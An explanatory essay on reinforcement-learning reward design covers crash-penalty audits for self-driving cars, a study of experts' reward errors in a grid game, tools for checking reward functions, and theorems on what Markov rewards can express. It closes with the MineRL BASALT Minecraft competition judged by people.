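Knox and colleagues used American crash statistics and research on drunk driving to estimate how far people drive between collisions. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

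The comparison is rough. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards. The human figures cover only collisions reported to the police, and a kilometre of junctions or crowds is presumably more dangerous than an average kilometre of road. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

A better defence is that a realistic penalty would stop the car from learning. An untrained car crashes often, so its best option would be not to drive, and it would never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues answer that researchers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The designers had used one penalty both to define good driving and to help an untrained car practise, but the right penalty for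 practice is far too low for a car on the road.

### What half a journey is worth

Knox and colleagues also tried to write parts of a better reward function. For progress, they considered rewarding the car for the fraction of the route it had completed. But a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with the second service. The value of being dropped somewhere along the way depends on what the passenger wanted to do at the destination, and a car usually cannot get that information.

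Obeying the law was harder still, because the penalties for breaking it, which include fines, lost time and occasionally prison, have no common unit. Existing measures of safety cover very little of the list. California requires companies to report how far their cars go between "disengagements", when the car leaves its autonomous mode or a safety driver takes over. A nervous safety driver takes over more often, which shortens this distance but may prevent collisions.

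Their most promising idea is to measure everything in money. Governments already put a dollar value on deaths when they decide how much to spend on road safety, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. Suppose a trip is worth $20 more to everyone involved than leaving the car parked, and the only possible accident kills one person. The car should then drive only if the risk of that accident is below 1 in 580,000, a far stricter limit than any of the published reward functions imply. Using money gives designers a defensible way to set a weight they had been guessing. But it doesn't settle whether a passenger's saved minutes should count against a pedestrian's risk of death at all, since the pedestrian gets nothing from the trip.

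### Thirty practitioners and a small game

The audit could identify faults in reward functions for driving, but it could not measure how often specialists get a reward function right, because there was no correct version to compare them with. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues used a game called Hungry Thirsty, whose goal is exact.

An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it is hungry on any step that doesn't follow a meal. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

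Designing a reward function for this game means choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. A correct reward function follows directly from the rules and gives 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. All the learning programs available in the study could learn from it.

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning program and its settings, and the ten whose agents did best would receive a $10 bonus.

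Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward function that was wrong for at least one arrangement of the food and water. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions worked, but only 14 still worked when they were as far apart as possible. One participant chose a reward of −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. To see what goes wrong, suppose for simplicity that thirst always returns ten steps after the agent leaves the water.

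| Reward on one round trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food (0.5 a step) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Eating until thirsty (1 a step) | 7 | 1 |
| Walking back thirsty (−0.05 a step) | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Average per step | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Average per step for staying at the water | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The trip is worth making when the food is near, but when it is far away, the agent earns more reward by standing at the water and never eating, which gives it a score of zero in the game. The participant had remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, but still included one in the reward function they submitted.

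Most of the errors arose because participants ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match, which they did in 83 percent of the sessions. But the agent maximises its total reward over 200 steps, so a mildly good condition that it can stay in indefinitely may beat a very good one that takes effort to reach. Only 30 percent said anything to suggest that they had considered this.

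Almost all the experts (97 percent) added shaping to their reward functions, although it was unnecessary. Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto advise rewarding only the goal, but one of their textbook's programs adds a bonus to encourage exploration.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means choosing a reward function that suits one learning program but does badly with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest arrangement, 15 had overfit. One participant tried a reward function with which a standard learning program kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps over 5,000 games, but rejected it for another with which the same program kept it fed for about 1,000.

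The figure of 15 out of 22 probably overstates the problem. Booth and colleagues tested each participant's reward functions with three standard programs, not with the participant's own settings, and counted overfitting if a function the participant had rejected did much better than the one they chose with even one program. Their computer experiments give stronger evidence. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent learned to play with each, then changed the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.11, so a reward function's success with one learner is a poor predictor of its success with another.

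It is unclear how far these results apply to professional work. An hour is not long, many participants were students, and the study used only one game. On the other hand, real tasks are much harder than choosing four numbers, and their designers rarely have an exact goal to check their answers against.

### Comparing rewards with people's rankings

Many of these errors would have been easy to catch before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to help practitioners catch them. A person ranks several patterns of behaviour from best to worst, and the coefficient measures how closely that ranking agrees with the one implied by the reward function. A person would presumably rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing third. The roundabout reward function ranks crashing above staying parked, so it agrees with the person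 on two of the three pairs. A designer who saw this could raise the collision penalty and check again.

This extends the audit's comparison of a crash with a parked car to any number of cases, without anyone having to give a drive a numerical score. The coefficient can also compare distributions of behaviour, such as a car that crashes once in 100 trips with one that never leaves home, so in principle it can detect a reward function that accepts too much risk. But people may find it hard to say whether one crash in 50,000 trips is acceptable if the alternative is no trips. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that the coefficient could mislead the designer if a person's stated preferences do not reflect their real beliefs.

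A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), moves from tuning reward functions to learning them. This makes it more important to hold back some rankings for testing, because a reward function fitted to a set of rankings will agree with them, and that agreement is weak evidence about cases that nobody ranked.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes another kind of tool, which looks for those cases by proposing driving scenes where the current reward function may produce bad behaviour, so that the designer can correct it. In one scene, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, although a standard measure of difficulty had rated such scenes easy. Using the program's scenes led to better reward functions than choosing scenes at random or choosing the most difficult ones. However, the designers in the experiment were simulated, and their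 corrections came from a known correct reward function, whereas a real designer might see the same crash and correct the wrong thing.

### Reward code written by language models

A language model can take over the trial and error. Given a description of the task and usually the simulator's source code, it writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy with each, evaluates the results, and asks the model to revise the most successful program. In one round for a simulated button-pressing task, a robot trained with the best of eight reward functions succeeded 89 percent of the time, while one trained with the worst never succeeded.

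*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such systems. The paper reports that reward functions written this way typically do far better than those written by people. The researchers also tested 30 proposed improvements to the procedure and found that only four clearly helped. They combined a few simple choices to build two systems that outscored the published ones in an overall ranking.

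The benchmarks in this comparison already scored robots' behaviour, and the researchers wanted to know whether robots with high scores were doing what people wanted. They rated 257 video clips of trained robots on how fully the robot completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked, without being told where each clip came from.

| Set of simulated tasks | Correlation between people's completion ratings and benchmark scores | 95 percent confidence interval |
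|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm moving objects) | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo (simple walking, swimming and reaching) | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (helping a person with care) | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

Only two people rated the clips, and both co-wrote the paper. On the 24 clips they both saw, they agreed fairly well about completion (correlation 0.83) but less well about naturalness. The intervals for the last two sets are wide, and HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. The study therefore shows that high scores sometimes go with bad behaviour, but it doesn't establish precisely how often.

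The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On HumanoidBench, bad movement could score well. The benchmark rewards an upright posture and forward speed, and nine of the 67 learned policies got more than 75 percent of the reward needed to count as a success. The raters judged all nine unnatural, as the humanoids flailed about instead of walking or crawling. The researchers also wrote simple programs by hand that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place, which suggests that the fault lay in the benchmark's reward function and not in the learning program.

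On Assistax, the raters judged the robot more favorably than its score suggested. They could see its arm reach the person, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot, so the simulator's score may have been more accurate here. Neither the video nor the reward function was enough to ensure gentle treatment. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch did well on the task's reward function, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

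Some of the automated systems use a vision-language model to evaluate a robot's behaviour from video frames, without access to the benchmark's score. The model in this study was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies but much less accurate on the highest-scoring ones. Its guidance therefore got worse as the robots improved, which is when the system had to choose between good policies and ones that only looked good.

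### How much better tools could fix

Defenders of the reward formulation can call all of these engineering faults that better tools will remove, and for many of them this is right. Anyone can calculate the returns for a crash and a parked car on paper before training begins, and doing so for the roundabout would show that the collision penalty was far too small. The Hungry Thirsty players missed a correct answer that was available from the start. The driving papers are also several years old, and later researchers can use the audit's checks. These cases show that specialists write bad reward functions, but they don't show that good ones are impossible.

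These tools are still limited by the judgement they start from. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs a person's ranking, and an automated search needs a score or a model's opinion of a video. If that judgement has a gap, a more powerful search is more likely to find it. The BIRD researchers expect the difference between high scores and natural behaviour to grow as these systems improve, unless the systems also aim for naturalness. The simulator records the excessive force on the patient's arm, so penalising it would be easy, but somebody would have to think of it first. Because designers can't foresee every situation, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the agent treat the reward function it was given only as evidence of what its designer wanted.

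Some of the disagreement about driving comes from people's different priorities rather than from an engineering fault. A passenger in a hurry and a parent who lives beside the road may rank the same two drives in opposite orders, and adjusting the reward function's weights to match one person's ranking better makes them match the other's worse. A tool can show both people how a given weight would affect travel time and collisions, but a company or a regulator still has to choose the weight.

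## A two-state task that no reward function can express

The designers of driving rewards made avoidable mistakes and had to serve people who wanted different things. But Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that even one person who knows exactly what she wants, makes no mistakes and has unlimited time cannot always write a suitable Markov reward function. Markov rewards, the standard kind, depend only on the latest step and not on what happened earlier.

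The example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose a machine visits a plant every morning and every evening, and each time either waters it or leaves it alone. The plant needs water once a day, and the owner doesn't mind when. The machine can observe only whether it is morning or evening, and the two alternate whatever it does.

### Why no four numbers work

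A reward function for this machine consists of four numbers, one for each action in the morning and one for each action in the evening. Because the machine's actions don't affect which state comes next, the return from any fixed policy is x + y, where x is the total discounted reward from the mornings and y is the total from the evenings. Let x₁ and y₁ be the values of x and y for watering, and x₀ and y₀ the values for not watering.

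| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the morning only | x₁ + y₀ | Yes |
| Water in the evening only | x₀ + y₁ | Yes |
| Water both times | x₁ + y₁ | No |
| Never water | x₀ + y₀ | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to x₀ + x₁ + y₀ + y₁, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable schedules get the highest possible return, V, then the unacceptable returns add up to 2V, and since neither can be above V, each must equal V. Any reward function that makes both acceptable schedules optimal therefore makes flooding and drought optimal too. Letting the acceptable schedules have slightly different returns doesn't help, because if both were higher than both unacceptable ones, the sums could not be equal.

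Abel and colleagues' proof also covers environments where actions change what comes next. If one optimal policy waters in the morning and another does not, both morning actions are optimal whatever the machine does in the evening. The same holds for the evening actions, so every combination is optimal.

The paper also contains a test for larger tasks. If a reward function ranks all the acceptable policies above all the others, one can turn any acceptable policy into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails this test. It has four acceptable policies, one for each direction, and changing "always left" into "always up" square by square produces unacceptable policies that go left on some squares and up on others.

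An owner who is happy with either schedule might pick one and reward that. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function makes it optimal. But they consider this too weak a test. Learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. Suppose the owner gives 1 for watering in the morning and −1 for watering in the evening. Never watering then earns 0 a day, which is more than the −1 for watering only in the evening, so if the tap is off in the mornings, the machine will let the plant die.

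Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. The share of inexpressible sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not isolated cases, but it is hard to say how many real goals are like this, because people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random.

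### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and reports if none does. It first calculates how often each acceptable policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. A policy's return is the sum of each of these counts times the corresponding reward, so any requirement on returns becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards.

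The algorithm then lists the neighbours, which are policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. It uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to search for a reward function that gives all the acceptable policies the same return and each neighbour a return at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, the algorithm has found a reward function that expresses the task. In the garden, the neighbours are "water both times" and "never water", and the largest ε is zero.

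The running time grows manageably with the length of the list of acceptable policies, but that list can be very long. Ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 policies. The designer must also know how the environment responds to every action. Bowling and colleagues object that defining goals by acceptable policies leaves little need for intelligence, because the agent could carry out a policy from the list.

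A reward function may also stop working when the environment changes. Abel and colleagues describe two worlds in which the agent should take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. In one world, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. The task there amounts to staying in the first state, so that state must earn more reward. The other world swaps the effects of the actions, so the second state must earn more, and no one set of state rewards works in both. The proof covers only rewards that depend solely on the state. A reward of 1 for the correct action in each state would work in both worlds, but Abel and colleagues suspect that rewards based on both state and action also fail in some harder cases.

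*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that should worry a designer more. A robot has to reach a goal without touching a wall. On one route, it is certain to scrape the wall once before reaching the goal. On the other, it reaches the goal without touching the wall with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it slips and gets stuck against the wall forever. The first route always fails the task, so the second is better for any p below 1.

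Suppose the designer gives 1 for reaching the goal and −r for every step in contact with the wall, with a discount rate of 0.8. Getting stuck costs r + 0.8r + 0.64r + …, which adds up to 5r. The returns are

scraping route: 0.8 − r

clear route: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

When p is 0.1, the clear route has the higher return as long as the penalty r is above 0.16. When p is 0.3, the scraping route returns 0.8 − r and the clear route returns 0.56 − 1.5r, so the scraping route has the higher return however large the penalty is, and raising the penalty widens the gap. A designer who tuned r on a dry floor would get the wrong behaviour on a wet one.

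### What memory can repair

Defenders of reward usually reply that these tasks seem impossible only because the state leaves something out. The gardening machine needs one bit of memory to record whether it has watered the plant today. The designer can then give a reward of 1 each evening if the plant got water exactly once that day, and 0 otherwise, so both good schedules earn more than both bad ones.

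The robot needs a bit that records whether it has touched the wall. If reaching the goal earns 1 only when the robot has not touched the wall, the scraping route returns 0 and the clear route returns 0.8(1 − p), so the clear route correctly ranks higher for every p below 1. A reward function can also express "always move in the same direction" once the agent remembers its first move.

This is a good reply, but memory multiplies the number of states. One bit of memory doubles it. Remembering which of four directions the agent moved in first, or that it has not moved yet, multiplies it by five. A robot that has to remember which of 20 rooms it has cleaned needs about a million times as many states. A program that learns a separate value for each state would have to gather experience in all of them, though a neural network can often carry over what it learned in one state to similar ones.

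Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues developed, keep the memory small by storing only what affects the reward. A reward machine has a few modes, with rules for which events move it between modes and how much reward each event brings. The garden needs only two modes, and each day starts in the first.

| Mode | Event | Reward | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet watered | Waters in the morning | 0 | Watered |
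| Not yet watered | Does nothing in the morning | 0 | Not yet watered |
| Not yet watered | Waters in the evening | 1 | Not yet watered (next day) |
| Not yet watered | Does nothing in the evening | 0 | Not yet watered (next day) |
| Watered | Waters in the evening | 0 | Not yet watered (next day) |
| Watered | Does nothing in the evening | 1 | Not yet watered (next day) |

If the agent's state includes the mode, the reward again depends only on the latest step, and ordinary learning methods apply.

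Temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, lets a designer state such a task without drawing the table. It has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The robot's formula is "no contact with the wall until the goal", whatever the chance of slipping. A taxi's might be "eventually pick up the passenger, and after that eventually deliver them". A program can translate the formula into modes and rewards, and the agent then tries to maximise the probability that the formula comes true.

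However, Littman and colleagues show that the ordinary version of the language can describe tasks that no program can reliably learn. Suppose an agent must stay in a good state forever and has two actions that might keep it there. If one never fails and the other fails once in a million steps, only the first achieves the goal. If both fail once in a million steps, neither is better, because both are certain to fail eventually. No finite number of trials can distinguish an action that never fails from one that almost never does.

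Littman and colleagues solve this by letting each requirement expire with a fixed probability at every step. With a 10 percent chance of expiry, an action that fails once in 1,000 steps meets the requirement about 99 percent of the time, so small errors in estimating the failure rate no longer matter much. But this also changes the goal from staying in the good state forever to staying there for about ten steps on average. They still call reward an excellent way to control agents, but they want people to write formulas and let programs turn those formulas into rewards.

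### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues showed that a Markov reward can express a goal exactly when the goal meets five conditions. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles that lead to different histories. Four of the conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

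| Condition | What it requires | A goal that may break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two histories, one is better or they are equally good | Serving both justice and mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Doing what most of a family wants |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third outcome does not change which is better | Keeping average risk below a limit |
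| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety first at any cost |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a number from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step | Keeping promises |

According to their theorem, a goal meets all five conditions if and only if every possible step t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

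u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here h is the rest of the history, u is its value, and an option with a higher expected u is always better. The discount can vary from step to step. It might be 1 until the last move of a game and 0 on that move.

The garden breaks the fifth condition. After a morning with water, doing nothing in the evening is better than watering, and after a dry morning it is worse. But multiplying a difference by a number from 0 to 1 cannot reverse it. So whichever evening action is better by itself, one of the two mornings breaks the condition. If the evening actions were equally good by themselves, they would have to stay equally good after any morning. Promises work the same way, since whether you should hand a friend £20 may depend on whether you borrowed it.

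The first four conditions are enough to give every complete history a value. A designer could then set the reward for each step to the amount that step adds to the value of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues note that calculating these rewards may require remembering everything that has happened. After a month of mornings and evenings, even the gardening machine could have any of about 10¹⁸ histories.

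A reward that uses the whole history can therefore express a goal that breaks only the fifth condition. It still ranks every option by a single expected number, so it can't express a goal that breaks any of the first four. The harder disputes are about whether reasonable goals break any of those four.

Completeness allows two outcomes to be equally good but not incomparable. Someone who finds two jobs equally good would choose either one if it offered slightly more money, while someone who cannot compare them may be just as stuck after the raise. An agent has to act, and its choices will amount to a ranking, but that ranking may be arbitrary and reflect little of what the person values.

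Bowling and colleagues think that no coherent goal can break transitivity. This is convincing for one person's goals but less so for a group's. Suppose three members of a family rank their holidays, from best to worst, as sea, mountains, city; mountains, city, sea; and city, sea, mountains. Two of the three prefer the sea to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to the city, and two prefer the city to the sea. No reward function can express this cycle of majority preferences, so a household robot would need some other way to choose the holiday.

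Independence has the best-known counterexample, the Allais paradox, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also cite. Many people would choose a certain $1 million over a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If both options are mixed with an 89 percent chance of nothing, they become an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people then choose the $5 million gamble, although independence requires them to choose the same way both times. Bowling and colleagues answer this kind of evidence by separating goals from behaviour, since people may choose in ways that don't serve their goals.

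Bowling and colleagues also argue against limits on average risk, using the animal that tossed a coin to choose between foraging and hiding. Once the coin has come up for foraging, the animal faces a 10 percent chance of death, twice its limit, so by its own standard it should hide. It goes out only because the coin might have landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues find it hard to see why a choice should depend on a past that did not happen. I find this persuasive for a single animal, but less so for a regulator limiting average accidents across thousands of cars, because the other outcomes do occur in other cars.

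Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a hospital robot must never accept any added risk of injury in order to save time. It must then prefer a slow, safe delivery to any gamble between a fast, safe delivery and an injury, however unlikely the injury. People often claim to have such priorities, but they accept a small risk of injury when they drive to the shops. A reward function with a very large penalty for injury can get as close to an absolute priority as a designer is likely to need, and differs from it only when the risk is tiny.

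### Several rewards and other languages for goals

Some researchers would keep several rewards separate instead of combining them. Skalse and Abate consider goals that rank policies by several expected returns at once. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of those returns gives the same ranking. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priorities between returns, ranking policies by how many targets they meet, or maximising one return once another has reached a threshold.

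A weighted sum also cannot express the goal of helping whoever is worst off. Suppose a carer divides ten hours between two patients and wants the one who gets less to have as much time as possible. Five hours each is best. But a weighted sum gives the even split a score between the scores for giving all ten hours to one patient or to the other, so the even split cannot score higher than both.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, ranks gambles by expected value, and that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The group's values must then be a weighted sum of its members' values. Defenders of reward can also use this result, since anyone who accepts its assumptions should want a weighted sum. The carer who rejects a weighted sum has to reject one of the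 assumptions, most naturally independence.

Some attitudes to risk are easier to accommodate. A cautious person might prefer 5 for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often explain this by assuming that each extra unit matters less than the one before, for instance by valuing a total at its square root. The certain option is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can value totals this way, because the value of another unit depends on how many the agent already has. Including the running total in the state would solve this problem, but it would not solve the problem for the carer's goal or a limit on average risk.

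Skalse and Abate also prove that a Markov reward typically cannot express goals about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. Someone who wants a fire exit but hopes never to use it has a goal like this.

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) solves the two-state task with two rewards and a minimum for the discounted total of each. In the garden, every watering would earn 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, with minimums of 2 and −8 and a discount rate of 0.9. The discounted number of waterings must then lie between 2 and 8. Watering once a day gives 5.3 or 4.7, depending on the time of day, while watering twice gives 10 and never watering gives 0. Miura proves that enough rewards with minimums can separate any acceptable policies from any unacceptable ones, provided that every policy takes a fixed action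 in each state and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. This may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies.

But the minimums apply only to averages. A machine that tossed a coin at every visit would score 5 and pass, even though on half of all days the plant would get water twice or not at all. Adding one bit of memory would rule this machine out.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues make a broader argument in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a reply to Silver's thesis about reward and intelligence. They argue that a single number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, in animals with several drives as well as in machines, and that relying on one makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely. Separate rewards make trade-offs easier to see and change, but an agent that can take only one action at a time still needs a rule for choosing which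 action to take.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward functions as one language for goals among many. The meaning of a reward function is the order in which it ranks policies, so two functions that give the same order mean the same thing, and a single reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They list other languages, including temporal logic and reward programs like those Davidson and colleagues made from people's games, and compare what each can express with how easy it is to compute with. Markov reward expresses less than many of the others, but it suits efficient planning methods, which helps to explain why the field keeps using it.

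Abel and Ho also point out that two descriptions of nearly the same goal can differ in how much they help. "Cook at home more" is easier to plan for than "eat out less", because you can start by thinking of a dish. But they overstate the 2021 theorem when they say it proves that every finite environment has an inexpressible task. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for every acceptable action and 0 for the rest always works.

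### When only the designer can see the score

Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to what they call objective goals, which are a designer's preferences over what she herself observes. She may see things the agent cannot, and her observations can include a record of the past. This version is closest to a teacher with a pupil or an owner with a robot. The gardening machine then needs no memory of its own, because an owner who saw what happened in the morning can give it the right reward in the evening.

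This ranks the four schedules correctly, but the machine may still find it hard to learn from. Suppose it starts by watering at random on half of its visits. Watering in the evening then earns 0.5 on average, and so does doing nothing, so the machine can't learn which is better. If it watered on 60 percent of mornings, doing nothing in the evening would earn 0.6 on average and watering 0.4, and it could begin to learn from the difference.

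None of these theorems shows that anyone delivers the reward. They support only the modest reading of the reward hypothesis, and the mathematics would be the same if nobody visited the garden. People can also judge whether a goal has been met when no reward function can express it. The owner could look through a week's diary and tell at once whether the machine had kept to an acceptable schedule, even though no four numbers can express her judgement.

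## Minecraft tasks judged by people

In a research competition called BASALT (the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), people judged how well agents performed tasks in Minecraft. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competition, told entrants that real-world tasks do not come with a reward function, and that designing one is often hard even for someone who can describe the task in words.

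*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild et al., 2021) proposed four tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world made of blocks, collect materials and build what they like. Entrants got a short written description of each task and a version of the game that gave no reward.

| Task | What the agent has to do (2022 version) | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
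| Find a cave | Look for a cave and stop inside it, without digging down from the surface | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | Make a beautiful waterfall with a bucket of water, then "photograph" it from a good spot | 5 minutes |
| Build an animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a village house, with a gate, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| Build a village house | Build a house that suits the village and stands in a sensible place, then turn slowly to show it | 12 minutes |

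Minecraft has no camera, so the photograph is whatever is on the screen when the agent ends its attempt. The agent has to decide when it has finished, because the game doesn't signal that the task is complete.

Many games used in research make their goal clear even without a score. In a lot of Atari games, a player who does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, so agents that only seek novelty still score well. Shah and colleagues also cite a simulated hopping robot that got the same reward at every step, whatever it did, and still reached about a third of an expert's score, because surviving is correlated with scoring well in that task. Minecraft doesn't point players toward a goal in this way, since a player who wanders off or digs a hole can keep playing.

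Entrants could use any method, including writing their own reward function, but they could not take extra information from the simulator, such as whether the agent was in a village. So, like an engineer with a robot in an ordinary room, they had to work out from images whether the agent had achieved anything.

### From pairs of videos to a ranking

The organisers recorded each submitted agent in the same set of new Minecraft worlds. A judge read the task description, watched recordings of two agents attempting the task in the same world, and decided which had done better or called it a draw.

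TrueSkill, a rating system developed for players of online games, turned these answers into scores. It estimates each agent's skill and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, while a draw brings the two closer together. Ratings change more after surprising results and for agents that have played few matches. With the usual settings, two new agents start at 25, and after one match the winner has about 29 and the loser about 21. If one agent has 35 and another 20 after many matches, each with an uncertainty of 2, beating the weaker agent raises the stronger one's rating by only about 0.02, whereas losing would lower it by about 1.6.

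To combine the four tasks, the organisers subtracted each task's average rating from each agent's rating, divided by the standard deviation, and averaged the results for each agent. They never divided by less than 1, because when all the agents are about equally bad at a task, the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it would exaggerate trivial differences. This mattered for the house task in 2021, when every score was between −0.12 and 0.18.

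Each agent ends up with a single score, but it is not a reward in the reinforcement learning sense. It arrives after the agent has finished, and it doesn't show whether a poor waterfall was due to the choice of cliff or the photograph. Because the score also depends on who else entered, scores from different years are hard to compare, as Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. But asking judges only which attempt was better avoids the disagreement about points seen among Starch and Elliott's teachers.

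### Acting without a reward by copying people

The organisers gave entrants recordings of people doing each task, including every key press and mouse movement. The simplest way to use them is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict from the screen what the person did next. The agent then does whatever the network predicts. This needs no reward, because the network learns from the person's recorded action at each moment, but it needs people who can already do the task.

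Cloning also treats all moments as equally important. The organisers' cloned agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one, presumably because pouring the water is such a small part of each recording. In a later collection of such recordings, a waterfall took 84 seconds on average, or 1,680 game steps. If the player pours the water in one of those steps, an agent that never pours fails the task even if it copies the other 1,679 steps perfectly.

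Thirty-seven teams took part in 2021, and ten of them entered agents for all four tasks. Most modified the organisers' cloning program. The three prizewinners did something different:

- KAIROS, with an average score of 0.67, combined imitation with hand-written rules. Its agent learned to move around by copying people, while a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images recognised caves, mountains and animals. When the classifier was confident that the agent was in a cave, a rule ended the attempt.
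- Obsidian (0.61) used a more advanced form of imitation, with a network that could remember earlier moments. The memory helped its agent to stay near a finished waterfall instead of walking away.
- NotYourRL (0.55) trained a network to predict which of two short clips was better, intending to use its output as a reward.

The team NotYourRL had no time to collect human opinions, so it labelled the clips automatically. It ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. A reward network trained on these labels picked the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training on its reward did not visibly improve the agent, and the team submitted a version trained only by imitation. The network may have learned to recognise human play without learning what makes a good pen or waterfall. Real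 human comparisons might have worked better, but the result shows that a reward can match its labels and still be of little use for training an agent.

Shah, Wang and colleagues think another round of judging could plausibly have reordered the top three. Without a reward function, contestants also could not easily tell whether a change had made their agent better. The public leaderboard had too few comparisons to help, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. The next year's competition included making a diamond shovel as a practice task with an ordinary reward, partly so that newcomers could get used to the software.

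### What won in 2022

The 2022 competition attracted 63 teams. They could start from VPT, a network OpenAI had trained on Minecraft videos, which could already move around the game. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports these scores, including those of two expert human players and an agent that acted at random.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
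|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning program from the organisers | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

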